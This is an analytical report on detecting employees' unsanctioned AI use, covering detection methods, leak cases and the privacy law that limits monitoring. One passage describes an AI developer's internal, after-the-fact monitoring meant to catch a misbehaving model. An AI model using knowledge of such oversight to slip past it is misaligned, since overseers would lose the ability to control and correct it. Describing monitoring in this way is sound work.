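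Berkeley Lab, one of the 17 national laboratories, has a much simpler rule that employees should use tools the laboratory provides or manages, not free or self-paid ones, for laboratory work. Which tool they may use depends on the data. CBorg, the laboratory's own AI service, is for non-sensitive work such as open research before publication. Gemini, under the laboratory's licence, may handle some internal information, and staff with the right approval may use it for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Export-controlled work and other sensitive uses need permission from the IT policy office.

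The third rule is the Energy Department's 2025 memo on DeepSeek. It covered personal devices on the department's networks as well as work computers, required staff to report violations, and allowed exceptions for research.

| Rule | What an investigator has to establish | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department policy | Whether the work was research, and whether the tool's approval covered the data | The prompt, and knowledge of the project |
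| Berkeley Lab guidance | Whether laboratory work went through a free or self-paid tool | Account type, then the purpose of the work |
| DeepSeek memo | Whether a device on the network used DeepSeek, and whether its user had an exception | Network logs and a list of exceptions |

The DeepSeek memo is the easiest to enforce with the logs most laboratories already have, because it names one company and covers every device on the network. The department's general policy is the hardest. If a physicist uses the same chatbot to analyse an experiment and to draft a purchasing decision, the policy covers only the purchasing decision, but both connections look alike in the logs. Investigators would also need the separate guidance the department promised on the line between official and personal use.

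The policy also tells staff to consider their prompts in aggregate, which software that judges one prompt at a time cannot check.

Berkeley Lab also bans outside AI bots from Zoom meetings. The bots appear in the participant list, so their use is one of the few kinds of unsanctioned AI use that everyone present can notice.

### How exceptions complicate detection

Suppose 60 researchers at a laboratory have permission to test DeepSeek's models, and 10 other people use them without permission. If all 70 appear in the network log, only 14% of the people flagged have broken the rule.

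The obvious remedy is to exclude everyone who has an exception. If the laboratory's list of exceptions omits six of the 60 people who have one, the log flags 16 people, ten of them correctly, and precision rises to 63%. The other six have to explain themselves because the laboratory did not update its list.

The list also hides misuse by the people on it. If two of the 60 have permission to test the model on public data but use it for unpublished weapons research, the laboratory then has 12 real cases, and the filtered log will include at most ten of them. The two missing cases may be the most serious, because people who get research exceptions tend to work on sensitive subjects.

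A laboratory can reduce both problems by attaching each exception to a particular account or machine as well as to a person. Tests of DeepSeek would then come from one known computer, and a connection from the same researcher's ordinary laptop would still raise an alert. This is less convenient for researchers, and some may be tempted to use the wrong machine.

### Secrets in a rival's model

For an AI developer, an outside model provider may also be a competitor. An engineer who pastes unreleased training code into a rival's chatbot gives that code to one of the few companies that could make full use of it. The rival may not know it has the code, and its contract or privacy policy may forbid it to look, but the engineer's employer would still have to rely on a competitor not to read or use it.

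AI developers have for years restricted how their own staff use chatbots. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told employees not to enter confidential material into chatbots, including Google's own. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app.

A complete ban on rivals' models would be hard to maintain, because developers need to compare their own models with them. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry.

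The dispute shows that a provider can recognise a competitor's staff among its users, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff lacked their employer's permission. A provider in this position has little reason to tell the employer privately about one careless engineer. It might instead close the account, or publicise the matter if that suits it.

A connection to a rival is therefore weak evidence of a leak. A developer could keep approved comparisons on separate accounts, using test material that contains no secrets. Connections from other accounts would then be unusual enough to follow up, and the developer could focus content inspection on source code and the names of unreleased projects.

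### A developer's own models outside approved systems

Staff can also misuse a model without sending anything to another company. AI developers use their own models for much of their work, often before release. Some researchers need versions without the safety filters that customers get, for instance to measure how much a model could help with a biological weapon. Using such a version is unsanctioned outside the approved project or outside the systems that log its use.

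Unsanctioned use at an AI developer lacks the usual signs because the traffic never leaves the company, the software is familiar, and the provider is the employer. The main evidence has to come from the developer's own records of who ran which model, on which machines and for what purpose.

Developers publish little about how they check these records. A risk report by Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company, done on stored records rather than in real time. It also lists monitoring of proposed code changes and general security monitoring. The report is about dangers from the models themselves, so these measures are probably meant mainly to catch a misbehaving model. The same records could also show that a person gave a model an unapproved task. Internal monitoring of this kind is still incomplete across the industry.

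Computing records can help detect unsanctioned model use even when an employee bypasses the approved interface. Large models need many specialised chips, and the software that shares those chips among projects normally records each job. If a cluster's records show 500 hours of model use in a week and the approved systems account for only 450, someone should be able to explain the other 50. The cause will often be a failed experiment or a test that someone forgot to register. The comparison cannot show what anyone asked the model.

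### Leak investigations and the Ding case

The best-documented theft of secrets from an AI developer involved files rather than prompts. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who worked on the supercomputers that train AI models, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The indictment and the Justice Department's statements show unusually clearly what Google detected and when.

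| Date | What happened | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | Nothing at the time |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account | Google's monitoring, within days |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of Ding's own work, and signed a statement about deleting them | An interview |
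| 29 December 2023 | Google learned that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive | Outside information |
| Soon afterwards | Google searched Ding's past network activity and found the earlier uploads | Stored logs |

The first upload went undiscovered for more than 19 months. The evidence was in the logs throughout, but nobody had a reason to search them until they heard about the start-up. The stored logs therefore helped greatly in reconstructing the theft but were of almost no use in stopping it.

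Google probably missed its best opportunity at the interview. Prosecutors said that Ding copied the stolen files to a personal computer after the interview, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. If Google had searched for earlier uploads when it confirmed the December one, it might have found them before he made that copy. An employer that catches an engineer pasting code into a rival's model should likewise check that person's past connections before accepting that this was the first time.

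The case is only a rough guide to AI use, because a thousand files leave a much larger trace than a few paragraphs in a chatbot. Even so, Google missed the files for a year.

Another developer, xAI, reported a faster discovery. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files to a personal system before leaving for OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying within weeks through a routine review of security logs.

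Investigators also work backwards from a leak. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff gave news articles about the company to an internal version of ChatGPT that could search company documents and messages. The tool suggested which files might have been the source and who had access to them. This could narrow a search considerably, but access is weak evidence of guilt, since many people who didn't leak a file may also have had access to it.

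### When the employer is also the provider

Many employees of AI developers presumably have personal accounts with their employer's chatbot. An engineer might use one to ask about an illness or to draft a complaint to a regulator about the company. The company already has these chats on its servers, whereas another employer would normally need the engineer's consent or a court's help to read them.

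Microsoft faced the same conflict with email. In 2012, while it was investigating a leak of unreleased Windows software, it read the messages in a blogger's Hotmail account without a court order. The search became public through court papers in 2014. Microsoft at first defended it as lawful, then promised to refer such cases to law enforcement rather than inspect customers' private content itself.

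In the Ding case, the uploads went to personal Google accounts, so Google was both the victim and the account provider. According to the indictment, the FBI obtained the contents of those accounts under a search warrant. This is a better model for AI developers because Google could establish from its own network logs that files had left, and an outside authority decided whether anyone should open the private accounts.

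A developer could apply the same separation to its chatbot. Its leak investigators would have full access to records of work accounts, but would have to treat an employee's personal account like any other customer's. To see its contents, they would have to go through the same process as an outside employer, and someone who does not report to them would decide on the request. The system would record every time an employee looks up a colleague's account.

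This would sometimes slow an investigation and might give a leaker time to delete chats. The developer can limit the harm by preserving the account's records without reading them while it seeks permission.

Without such a separation, the developer may lose information overall. Staff who think security officers read their private chats can easily use a rival's service instead, and some may be especially wary after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI. Their innocent questions about health or money would then appear in the network logs as connections to a competitor and make a real leak harder to notice.

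## What each method costs employees in privacy, and what the law allows

An employer that looks for unsanctioned model use mostly collects information about employees who have followed the rules. In both Europe and the United States, it can fairly easily justify logging which sites employees connect to. Keeping a readable copy of everything they type is often lawful in the United States but much harder to justify in Europe.

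### The five methods compared

| Method | Data taken | Content or metadata | Who else it exposes | Typical retention | Reach into private life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Sites contacted, times, amounts sent | Metadata, unless the proxy decrypts | Visitors who use the network | 6 to 12 months under French guidance | Personal browsing on work computers |
| Endpoint scans | AI programs, settings, sometimes saved sessions | Metadata, unless the sensor copies sessions | Anyone who shares the computer | 13 months at Uber | Follows the laptop home |
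| Content inspection | Prompts and files | Content | People named in the text | The employer decides | Any private message that passes through it |
| Provider records | Chats in company accounts; at most the existence and dates of personal ones | Both | People named in the chats | Up to 6 years for Claude Enterprise's activity feed | Small for company accounts, very large for personal ones |
| Colleagues' reports | What someone saw, heard or suspects | Either | The reporter and bystanders | At least until the case closes | Anything a colleague happens to know |

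Network logs, in their usual form, intrude least on employees' privacy, because they show little more than that a virologist contacted a chatbot at 14:10. Scans for AI software come next, because they collect similar facts but continue when employees take their laptops home. Reports from colleagues affect few people, but they can reveal an illness or a divorce that no sensor would record. Company accounts hold whole conversations, although employees who know that the account belongs to the employer can keep private matters out of it. Decrypting all traffic through a proxy intrudes most, because it also exposes employees' exchanges with their bank, doctor and webmail, and they cannot choose to keep these out.

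The employer's settings can change this order. Software that checks each prompt and immediately discards those that match no rule may be less intrusive than an archive of company chats. An endpoint sensor that copies agents' saved sessions ranks with content inspection. Reading the chats in an employee's personal account would be more intrusive than anything else in the table, but an employer can rarely get them from the provider.

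How much privacy employees lose also depends on when a person reads the data. Analysts at the hypothetical contractor would read the prompts of 99 innocent people a month if they opened one after every first alert, but only about five if they waited for a second, independent signal, even though the contractor collects the same data in both cases.

### Costs that are easy to overlook

Even a sensor that never reads content, like the one Canale and Soulis built, can produce a record of someone's day. Eight hourly scans on 220 working days produce 1,760 observations of each person a year. Although each observation reveals almost nothing alone, together they may show when a biologist starts work, takes breaks and finishes, or that they are away every Thursday afternoon, perhaps for medical treatment. Leaving names out of the company-wide report helps only a little, because a laptop usually belongs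 to one person.

Prompts can reveal far more than a browsing history because people explain their situation in full sentences. An employee might ask a chatbot whether a new symptom is serious, how to contest custody of a child, or how to answer a disciplinary letter. The prompt may also reveal private details about a spouse, child or colleague who has never used the employer's network and was not told about the monitoring.

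Data protection law treats some of this information as especially sensitive, including data on health and trade union membership. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, compares two banks. One monitors transactions for fraud and collects no sensitive data. The other monitors all email for the same reason and is likely to capture messages to a union representative or an occupational health service, so it needs an additional legal condition even though it does not want those messages. An employer that inspects every prompt also needs such a condition, because it is likely to capture similar information.

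A false accusation also harms the person accused. If a technician wrongly reports a colleague for photographing a protocol, the laboratory holds a file that links the colleague's name to a security breach. The colleague may have a right to see that file, and seeing it could reveal who made the report. The ICO advises employers to let workers see and challenge what monitoring appears to show about them, and it would make sense to let them do the same with reports.

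### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR requires employers to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent seldom qualifies, because an employee who fears for their job cannot freely refuse. For the same reason, an employee's click on "I have read this" in a monitoring notice is evidence that the employer informed them, but not that they consented.

Employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in security as the legal basis for monitoring. The employer must have a genuine purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and the employee's interests must not outweigh the employer's. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a state laboratory would normally rely on its public task instead. The GDPR's security duty is not a sufficient legal basis by itself. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), the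 French data protection authority's guidance on web proxies that filter traffic, explains that this duty alone does not legally oblige anyone to install such a proxy.

Minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. If an institute wants to know whether its staff use unapproved chatbots, it needs the site's name but not the full web address, which may contain a search term or a password.

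An impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks, made before monitoring starts. CNIL says an employer should carry one out if its proxy meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Under European guidelines, employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them. A proxy that logs all staff all day will therefore nearly always meet two of the criteria.

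### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The most important European judgment on reading employees' messages concerns a Romanian company that had banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it showed an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, charts of his internet activity. He said he had used his Yahoo Messenger account only for work. Fifty minutes later, the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and fiancée, and it went on to dismiss him.

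In 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life. He had signed his employer's ban on personal use of company computers, but nobody seemed to have told him in advance that the company might read his messages. Similarly, a laboratory that only bans outside chatbots in its policy has not warned employees that it will read their prompts.

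The judgment sets out six factors that national courts should consider:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
4. whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim
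5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results only for its stated aim
6. whether there were safeguards, in particular against reading content without advance notice

The ruling still lets employers check how staff do their jobs, and the Court gives states considerable freedom in how they regulate this. In *López Ribalda v. Spain*, summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022), the Court accepted a supermarket's secret filming of employees it reasonably suspected of theft. That case supports a targeted investigation after a serious alert, but offers little support for permanently monitoring everyone.

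The right to privacy also covers metadata. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom*, a college collected data on an employee's calls, email and internet use without telling her. The Court found that this interfered with her private life even though the college had not used the data against her. An employer that secretly stores such data therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody has looked at it.

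The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025) is a closer parallel to provider records. A company asked a phone operator for details of an employee's roaming calls. It was entitled to call data to work out who should pay, but it used the data to check whether the employee had been abroad on days when the attendance register showed him at work. It also received the numbers he had been in contact with, which it did not need. Ukraine's courts decided that none of this was personal data. The European Court disagreed and found a violation because those courts had never properly weighed the employee's privacy. It did not decide whether the company's check could have been justified.

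The same problem could arise with AI accounts. An employer might obtain a list of accounts under its email domain to bring them under company control, then use the dates of last activity to question people about their working hours. The employer would have to justify that second purpose separately.

### French duties and recent fines

French labour law also requires employers to tell employees about any device before using it to collect personal information about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, which represents staff, before introducing any means of monitoring employees' activity. The law also requires any restriction on employees' rights to suit the nature of the work and be proportionate to its aim. CNIL recommends consulting staff representatives about web proxies even where the law does not require it.

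In December 2024, the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company had filmed its staff continuously with sound, and its software measured how long they spent on websites it had classed as productive or unproductive.

Slovenia's largest data protection fine so far also concerned an employer. According to the law firm CMS, the employer used secretly installed software to record certain employees' screens, and sometimes sound, for months. The software captured private email as well as work. In December 2025 the regulator found that the employer had no lawful basis for the monitoring, and fined it €71,474 and the person responsible €4,000.

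Regulators can also fine employers for how they handle the data afterwards. The European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines a company EUR 25 500 over employee access rights* reports an October 2026 decision against Techpartner, an Italian company, concerning corporate email accounts and an employee's right to access data.

These fines are too small to deter a large defence contractor. The cases are also weak guidance on AI detection, because the French and Slovenian employers used obviously excessive methods. No regulator has yet published a decision on the harder case of a secure facility that openly inspects prompts for dangerous material.

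### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and the ICO's guidance is the most practical of the European documents. It tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that works and not to monitor "just in case". Excessive monitoring is unlawful even if a written policy allows it. An employer also cannot rely on a rule that it ignores in practice, so if managers have openly tolerated chatbot use for a year, the employer would struggle to justify new monitoring by citing a ban on chatbots.

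The ICO also suggests blocking some sites instead of monitoring how people use them. This suits a laboratory that has no approved use for outside chatbots. Blocking still records each refused connection, but the laboratory has much less reason to read anyone's text.

Covert monitoring requires suspicion of a crime or gross misconduct, an impact assessment and approval from senior management. It must be brief and end when the investigation ends. Investigators should destroy any unrelated information they find, unless no employer could reasonably ignore it. They should also normally avoid monitoring communications that workers would expect to be private, such as personal email. A personal chatbot account seems very similar.

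### What US law allows

US federal law gives private employers much more freedom. The main statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, includes the Wiretap Act, which forbids intercepting the content of communications in transit. A proxy that decrypts and copies prompts is probably intercepting content, so the employer needs an exception. The simplest is consent, which federal law requires from only one party to the communication.

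Employers usually obtain that consent with a sign-in banner stating that the employer monitors the system and that using it means agreeing to this. Such consent would be doubtful under European law because the alternative is to stop working, but US courts generally accept it. The banner should say that monitoring includes the content of AI prompts, since a vague warning could lead to a dispute about what employees agreed to. GSA's interim chatbot policy, for example, tells staff that the agency monitors internet traffic, including traffic to public language models, but does not say whether anyone reads their prompts.

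Some states require more than federal law does. New York requires private employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and get their acknowledgement. California's wiretapping law generally requires the consent of every party to a confidential communication, and it is unclear how that applies when one party is a chatbot. California's privacy act also covers employees' data. *Web Filtering* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, recommends CNIL's guidance to California employers and notes that the state's privacy agency was examining employers' compliance.

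A banner covers only the employer's own systems. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness*, a gym used a login saved on a work computer to open a former employee's private email. A federal court in New York held that this broke the Stored Communications Act, another part of the 1986 law. An analyst who finds a work laptop signed in to a personal ChatGPT account should therefore not open the chats.

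Public employers must also respect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had given Sergeant Jeff Quon a work pager. The city's computer policy told staff to expect no privacy, but a supervisor had said he would not read officers' messages if they paid for excess use. When Quon repeatedly exceeded the limit, the department obtained two months of message transcripts from the pager company to check whether the limit was too low for police work. It removed the messages he had sent off duty. On an average working day, he sent or received 28 messages, three of them about police business.

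The US Supreme Court upheld the search. It assumed, without deciding, that Quon could reasonably expect some privacy, and found that the department had a legitimate work purpose and had not gone too far. It also said that a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive one was possible. This is the clearest difference from *Bărbulescu*, where having a less intrusive option counts against the employer.

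Private contractors and most staff at contractor-run national laboratories have less constitutional protection, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The amendment could still apply if the government ordered or directed a company's search.

### Should a pathogen institute decrypt everything?

A hypothetical private institute in France has 300 staff, 30 of whom work in a high-containment laboratory. It wants to decrypt all web traffic to find unsanctioned model use. Each employee's computer makes about 2,000 web requests a day, 20 of them to AI services. The institute could choose between three designs.

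| Design | Requests opened each day | What it can find | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination log for all staff | 0 | Contact with known AI services | The account and the text |
| Decrypt known AI services on the containment laboratory's computers | 600 | Personal accounts, and protected text in prompts | Unlisted services, and other staff's prompts |
| Decrypt everything | 600,000 | The same for all staff, and some unlisted services | Private devices |

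The institute clearly has a legitimate purpose, since a leaked protocol could endanger many people. Necessity is the harder part of the test. If the institute bans all outside models, the log already shows which computers contacted one, and full decryption would add little for most staff. The log is not enough if the institute licenses a chatbot and needs to distinguish company accounts from personal ones, or if it has to know whether a protocol left the institute. Either need justifies decrypting connections to AI services, but not connections to a bank.

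Only full decryption catches AI services missing from the security team's catalogue. Before adopting it, the institute could use the log to review new or unusual destinations and add any AI services to the catalogue. It could also block unknown sites on the 30 most sensitive computers. It would have a serious argument for decrypting a thousand times as many requests only if those measures failed.

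CNIL's recommendation accepts decryption for finding malicious files, under strict conditions. The employer should exclude sites that pose no particular risk, such as those of banks, health services and public bodies, and should not keep what people send or receive unless it detects malicious code. A prompt containing a dangerous protocol is not malicious code, so a proxy run on these terms would not keep it. If the institute already decrypts traffic to look for malware, it cannot simply start storing prompts too, because that is a new purpose with a much greater effect on privacy.

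The recommendation is not binding and only partly fits the case. CNIL's *Consultation sur le projet de recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire* (2026) confirms that the recommendation does not cover data loss prevention or endpoint detection tools. It also says that CNIL added a warning against excessive surveillance of employees after the public consultation. A court would probably apply the general tests in a similar way, but none has done so yet.

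The second design therefore looks defensible, but the third does not. Before using the second, the institute would have to complete an impact assessment, consult the works council and tell staff which connections it decrypts, including when they work from home. It should discard any prompt that matches no rule. In the United States, a similar private institute could probably decrypt everything if it displayed a well-written banner, but its employees would lose just as much privacy.

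### What monitoring does to behaviour

Most research on employee monitoring concerns performance monitoring, such as keystroke counting, rather than security monitoring. Two meta-analyses from 2022 combine much of it. Ravid and colleagues covered 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no improvement in performance (a correlation of −0.01) and slightly more stress (0.11). They also found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. Siegel, König and Lazar found slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or wasting time (0.09).

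These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, so a correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in counterproductive behaviour. Part of that correlation may also arise because employers monitor staff who already break rules.

Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether monitoring causes misconduct. They gave about 200 US employees a set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers concluded that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct, and that fair treatment weakens this effect. Cheating on a short task has no serious consequences, though, so the result may not apply to a weapons engineer who could lose a career for misconduct.

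Field evidence suggests that monitoring can reduce misconduct when it measures it directly. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 US restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Detectable theft fell by about a fifth, mainly because employees changed their behaviour, not because dishonest ones left. Some theft may have shifted to methods the software could not detect, just as staff whose work devices are monitored may switch to a private phone.

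People also hide harmless or useful behaviour from observers. In a field experiment at a Chinese phone factory, Bernstein (2012) put curtains around some production lines, and their output rose by roughly 10% to 15%. Without the curtains, workers had hidden their own process improvements to avoid explaining them. Staff who find a good use for a chatbot might hide it too, and the employer would lose the chance to approve it.

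Surveys measure only attitudes, but those attitudes matter for trust and recruitment. In a poll that Personnel Today reported alongside the ICO's guidance, 83% of people considered monitoring of personal devices intrusive, and 77% said the same of screenshots or webcam images. Monitoring of timekeeping and access was the least unpopular practice, but 47% still considered it intrusive. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that fewer than one in five would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them.

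There seems to be little or no direct evidence on whether security monitoring makes employees less willing to speak up. The closest evidence comes from outside the workplace. Penney (2016) compared page views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, although reading the articles was legal. If employees react similarly, some may stop looking up how to report a safety problem.

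A simple calculation shows why this could matter. An employer has 100 incidents a year, 40 of them on private devices that its monitoring cannot observe. Colleagues report 20% of all incidents, so without monitoring it learns of 20. It then adds monitoring that independently finds half of the other 60, but the monitoring also halves the rate of reporting. It now learns of

60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) + 40 × 0.1 = 37 incidents.

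The total number of incidents the organisation learns of rises from 20 to 37, but the number on private devices falls from eight to four. These figures are invented, and the actual loss of reports may be much smaller. But any loss most affects the detection of incidents that only people can notice.

### How monitoring can expose a whistleblower

A whistleblower at a pathogen laboratory leaves the same kinds of traces as someone who misuses a chatbot. A network log may show a visit to a regulator's reporting page. Content inspection may flag a complaint that quotes a restricted protocol, or capture a draft the employee asked a chatbot to improve. An endpoint scan may show who was working when someone sent an anonymous report. An investigator looking into something else could identify the whistleblower by accident.

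Employers have used monitoring against employees who brought legal claims against them. Alison Halford, then Britain's highest-ranking female police officer, brought a sex discrimination case after the police repeatedly refused her a promotion. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights found it reasonably likely that the police had intercepted calls on her office telephones, mainly to gather material for their defence, and held that this violated her rights.

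A US case involved a workplace more like the laboratories in question. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had secretly monitored five of its scientists, who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The FDA said it was looking for the source of leaked confidential information. Its software captured images of the scientists' screens, including messages to members of Congress and drafts of complaints. A contractor later posted tens of thousands of pages of this material on a public website, apparently by mistake.

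The FDA case shows how a search for a leak can expose lawful reports even if it begins with a real concern. Employers who retaliate may be punished afterwards under whistleblower statutes, but they will still know who complained. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, responded in 2012 by asking agencies to ensure that their monitoring did not target lawful disclosures.

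An employer can reduce the risk by excluding known reporting sites from decryption and from searchable logs. That does not protect an employee who drafts a complaint in an ordinary chatbot. Staff therefore need to know which channels the employer does not monitor, and which of its tools store what they type.

### Safeguards on the collected data

The most useful safeguard is to separate the people who hold the data from those who can use it. The team that runs the proxy could keep the logs under code numbers, while another office holds the list matching numbers to names. Investigators would work with the numbers until they had enough evidence to ask for a name. CNIL also recommends restricting log access to authorised administrators who sign a confidentiality clause and use multifactor authentication.

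Dual approval requires two people to agree before anyone reads a prompt or learns a name. One approver could come from security and the other from the legal or data protection office. If each approves one in ten unjustified requests, and they judge independently, both will approve only one in a hundred. The benefit largely disappears if the second approver works for the first, or if both sign whatever the head of security sends them. In an emergency, such as an upload in progress, one person could approve access and the other review it the next day.

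Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much data anyone can misuse, but it also destroys evidence that security teams may need. CNIL's usual period for logs is six months to a year. In the Ding case, Google found uploads in its old logs that were roughly 8 to 19 months old. With six months of logs it would have found none of them, and with a year only the more recent ones.

CNIL allows longer periods if the employer justifies and documents them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep content for days, ordinary logs for six months, and a minimal record of large transfers from restricted systems for two or three years. That record needs only the time, amount, destination and a code number for the user. It could have revealed Ding's transfer of a thousand files, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a pasted paragraph, so the employer should not use the same grounds to keep records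 of everyone's small transfers.

An independent audit checks whether the other safeguards work in practice. The monitoring system should record every search an investigator makes, along with its case number. The auditor can then look for searches without a case, repeated searches for the same person, and data that should already have been deleted. They should pay particular attention to searches for people who have recently made a report. An auditor who reports to the head of security is not independent, so a board committee, an inspector general or an outside firm would be better. Staff representatives should see at least the totals.

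### How much privacy cleared staff give up

Security officers can reasonably reply that people who work with weapons designs or dangerous pathogens know the job involves intrusion and accept background checks, questions about money and foreign contacts, and searches at the gate. A leak from their workplace could also do far more harm than one from an ordinary office.

An employee's job can affect how much privacy the law protects. The ICO says that a miner working underground, unlike an office worker, can reasonably expect to wear a tracking device. In *Adomaitis v. Lithuania*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of intercepted calls in disciplinary proceedings, partly because the applicant was a prison governor. In *Wretlund v. Sweden*, listed in the Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, the Court rejected as inadmissible a complaint about compulsory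 drug tests at a nuclear plant. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld background checks on contract staff at a NASA laboratory, partly because the law restricted what the government could do with the answers.

These cases support more monitoring of people in sensitive jobs, but each concerned a specific measure. The miner's tracker shows where to send a rescue team but does not record conversations. The Lithuanian authorities monitored the governor for a year as part of a criminal investigation into suspected corruption. A proxy that stores every prompt collects more than a drug test does, including information the employer never set out to find.

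The reply that employees agreed to monitoring also does not apply to everyone on the network. A weapons laboratory employs canteen staff, accountants and visiting students who have never held a clearance, and cleared employees' families have not agreed to be monitored. Someone who accepts monitoring to protect secrets does not automatically agree to let a manager use it to check their working hours or find out who complained to the inspector general.

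The case for monitoring is strongest for a computer in a restricted area that is used only for restricted work. An employer can reasonably log and inspect everything on it, as long as the people who use it know this and have somewhere else to make a private call or look up a doctor. The case is weaker for the same person's ordinary office laptop and weakest for their own phone at home, even though some of the most serious unsanctioned use may happen there. The employer has to rely mostly on colleagues and the employee's own judgement for that use, so it has a practical reason to keep their trust.
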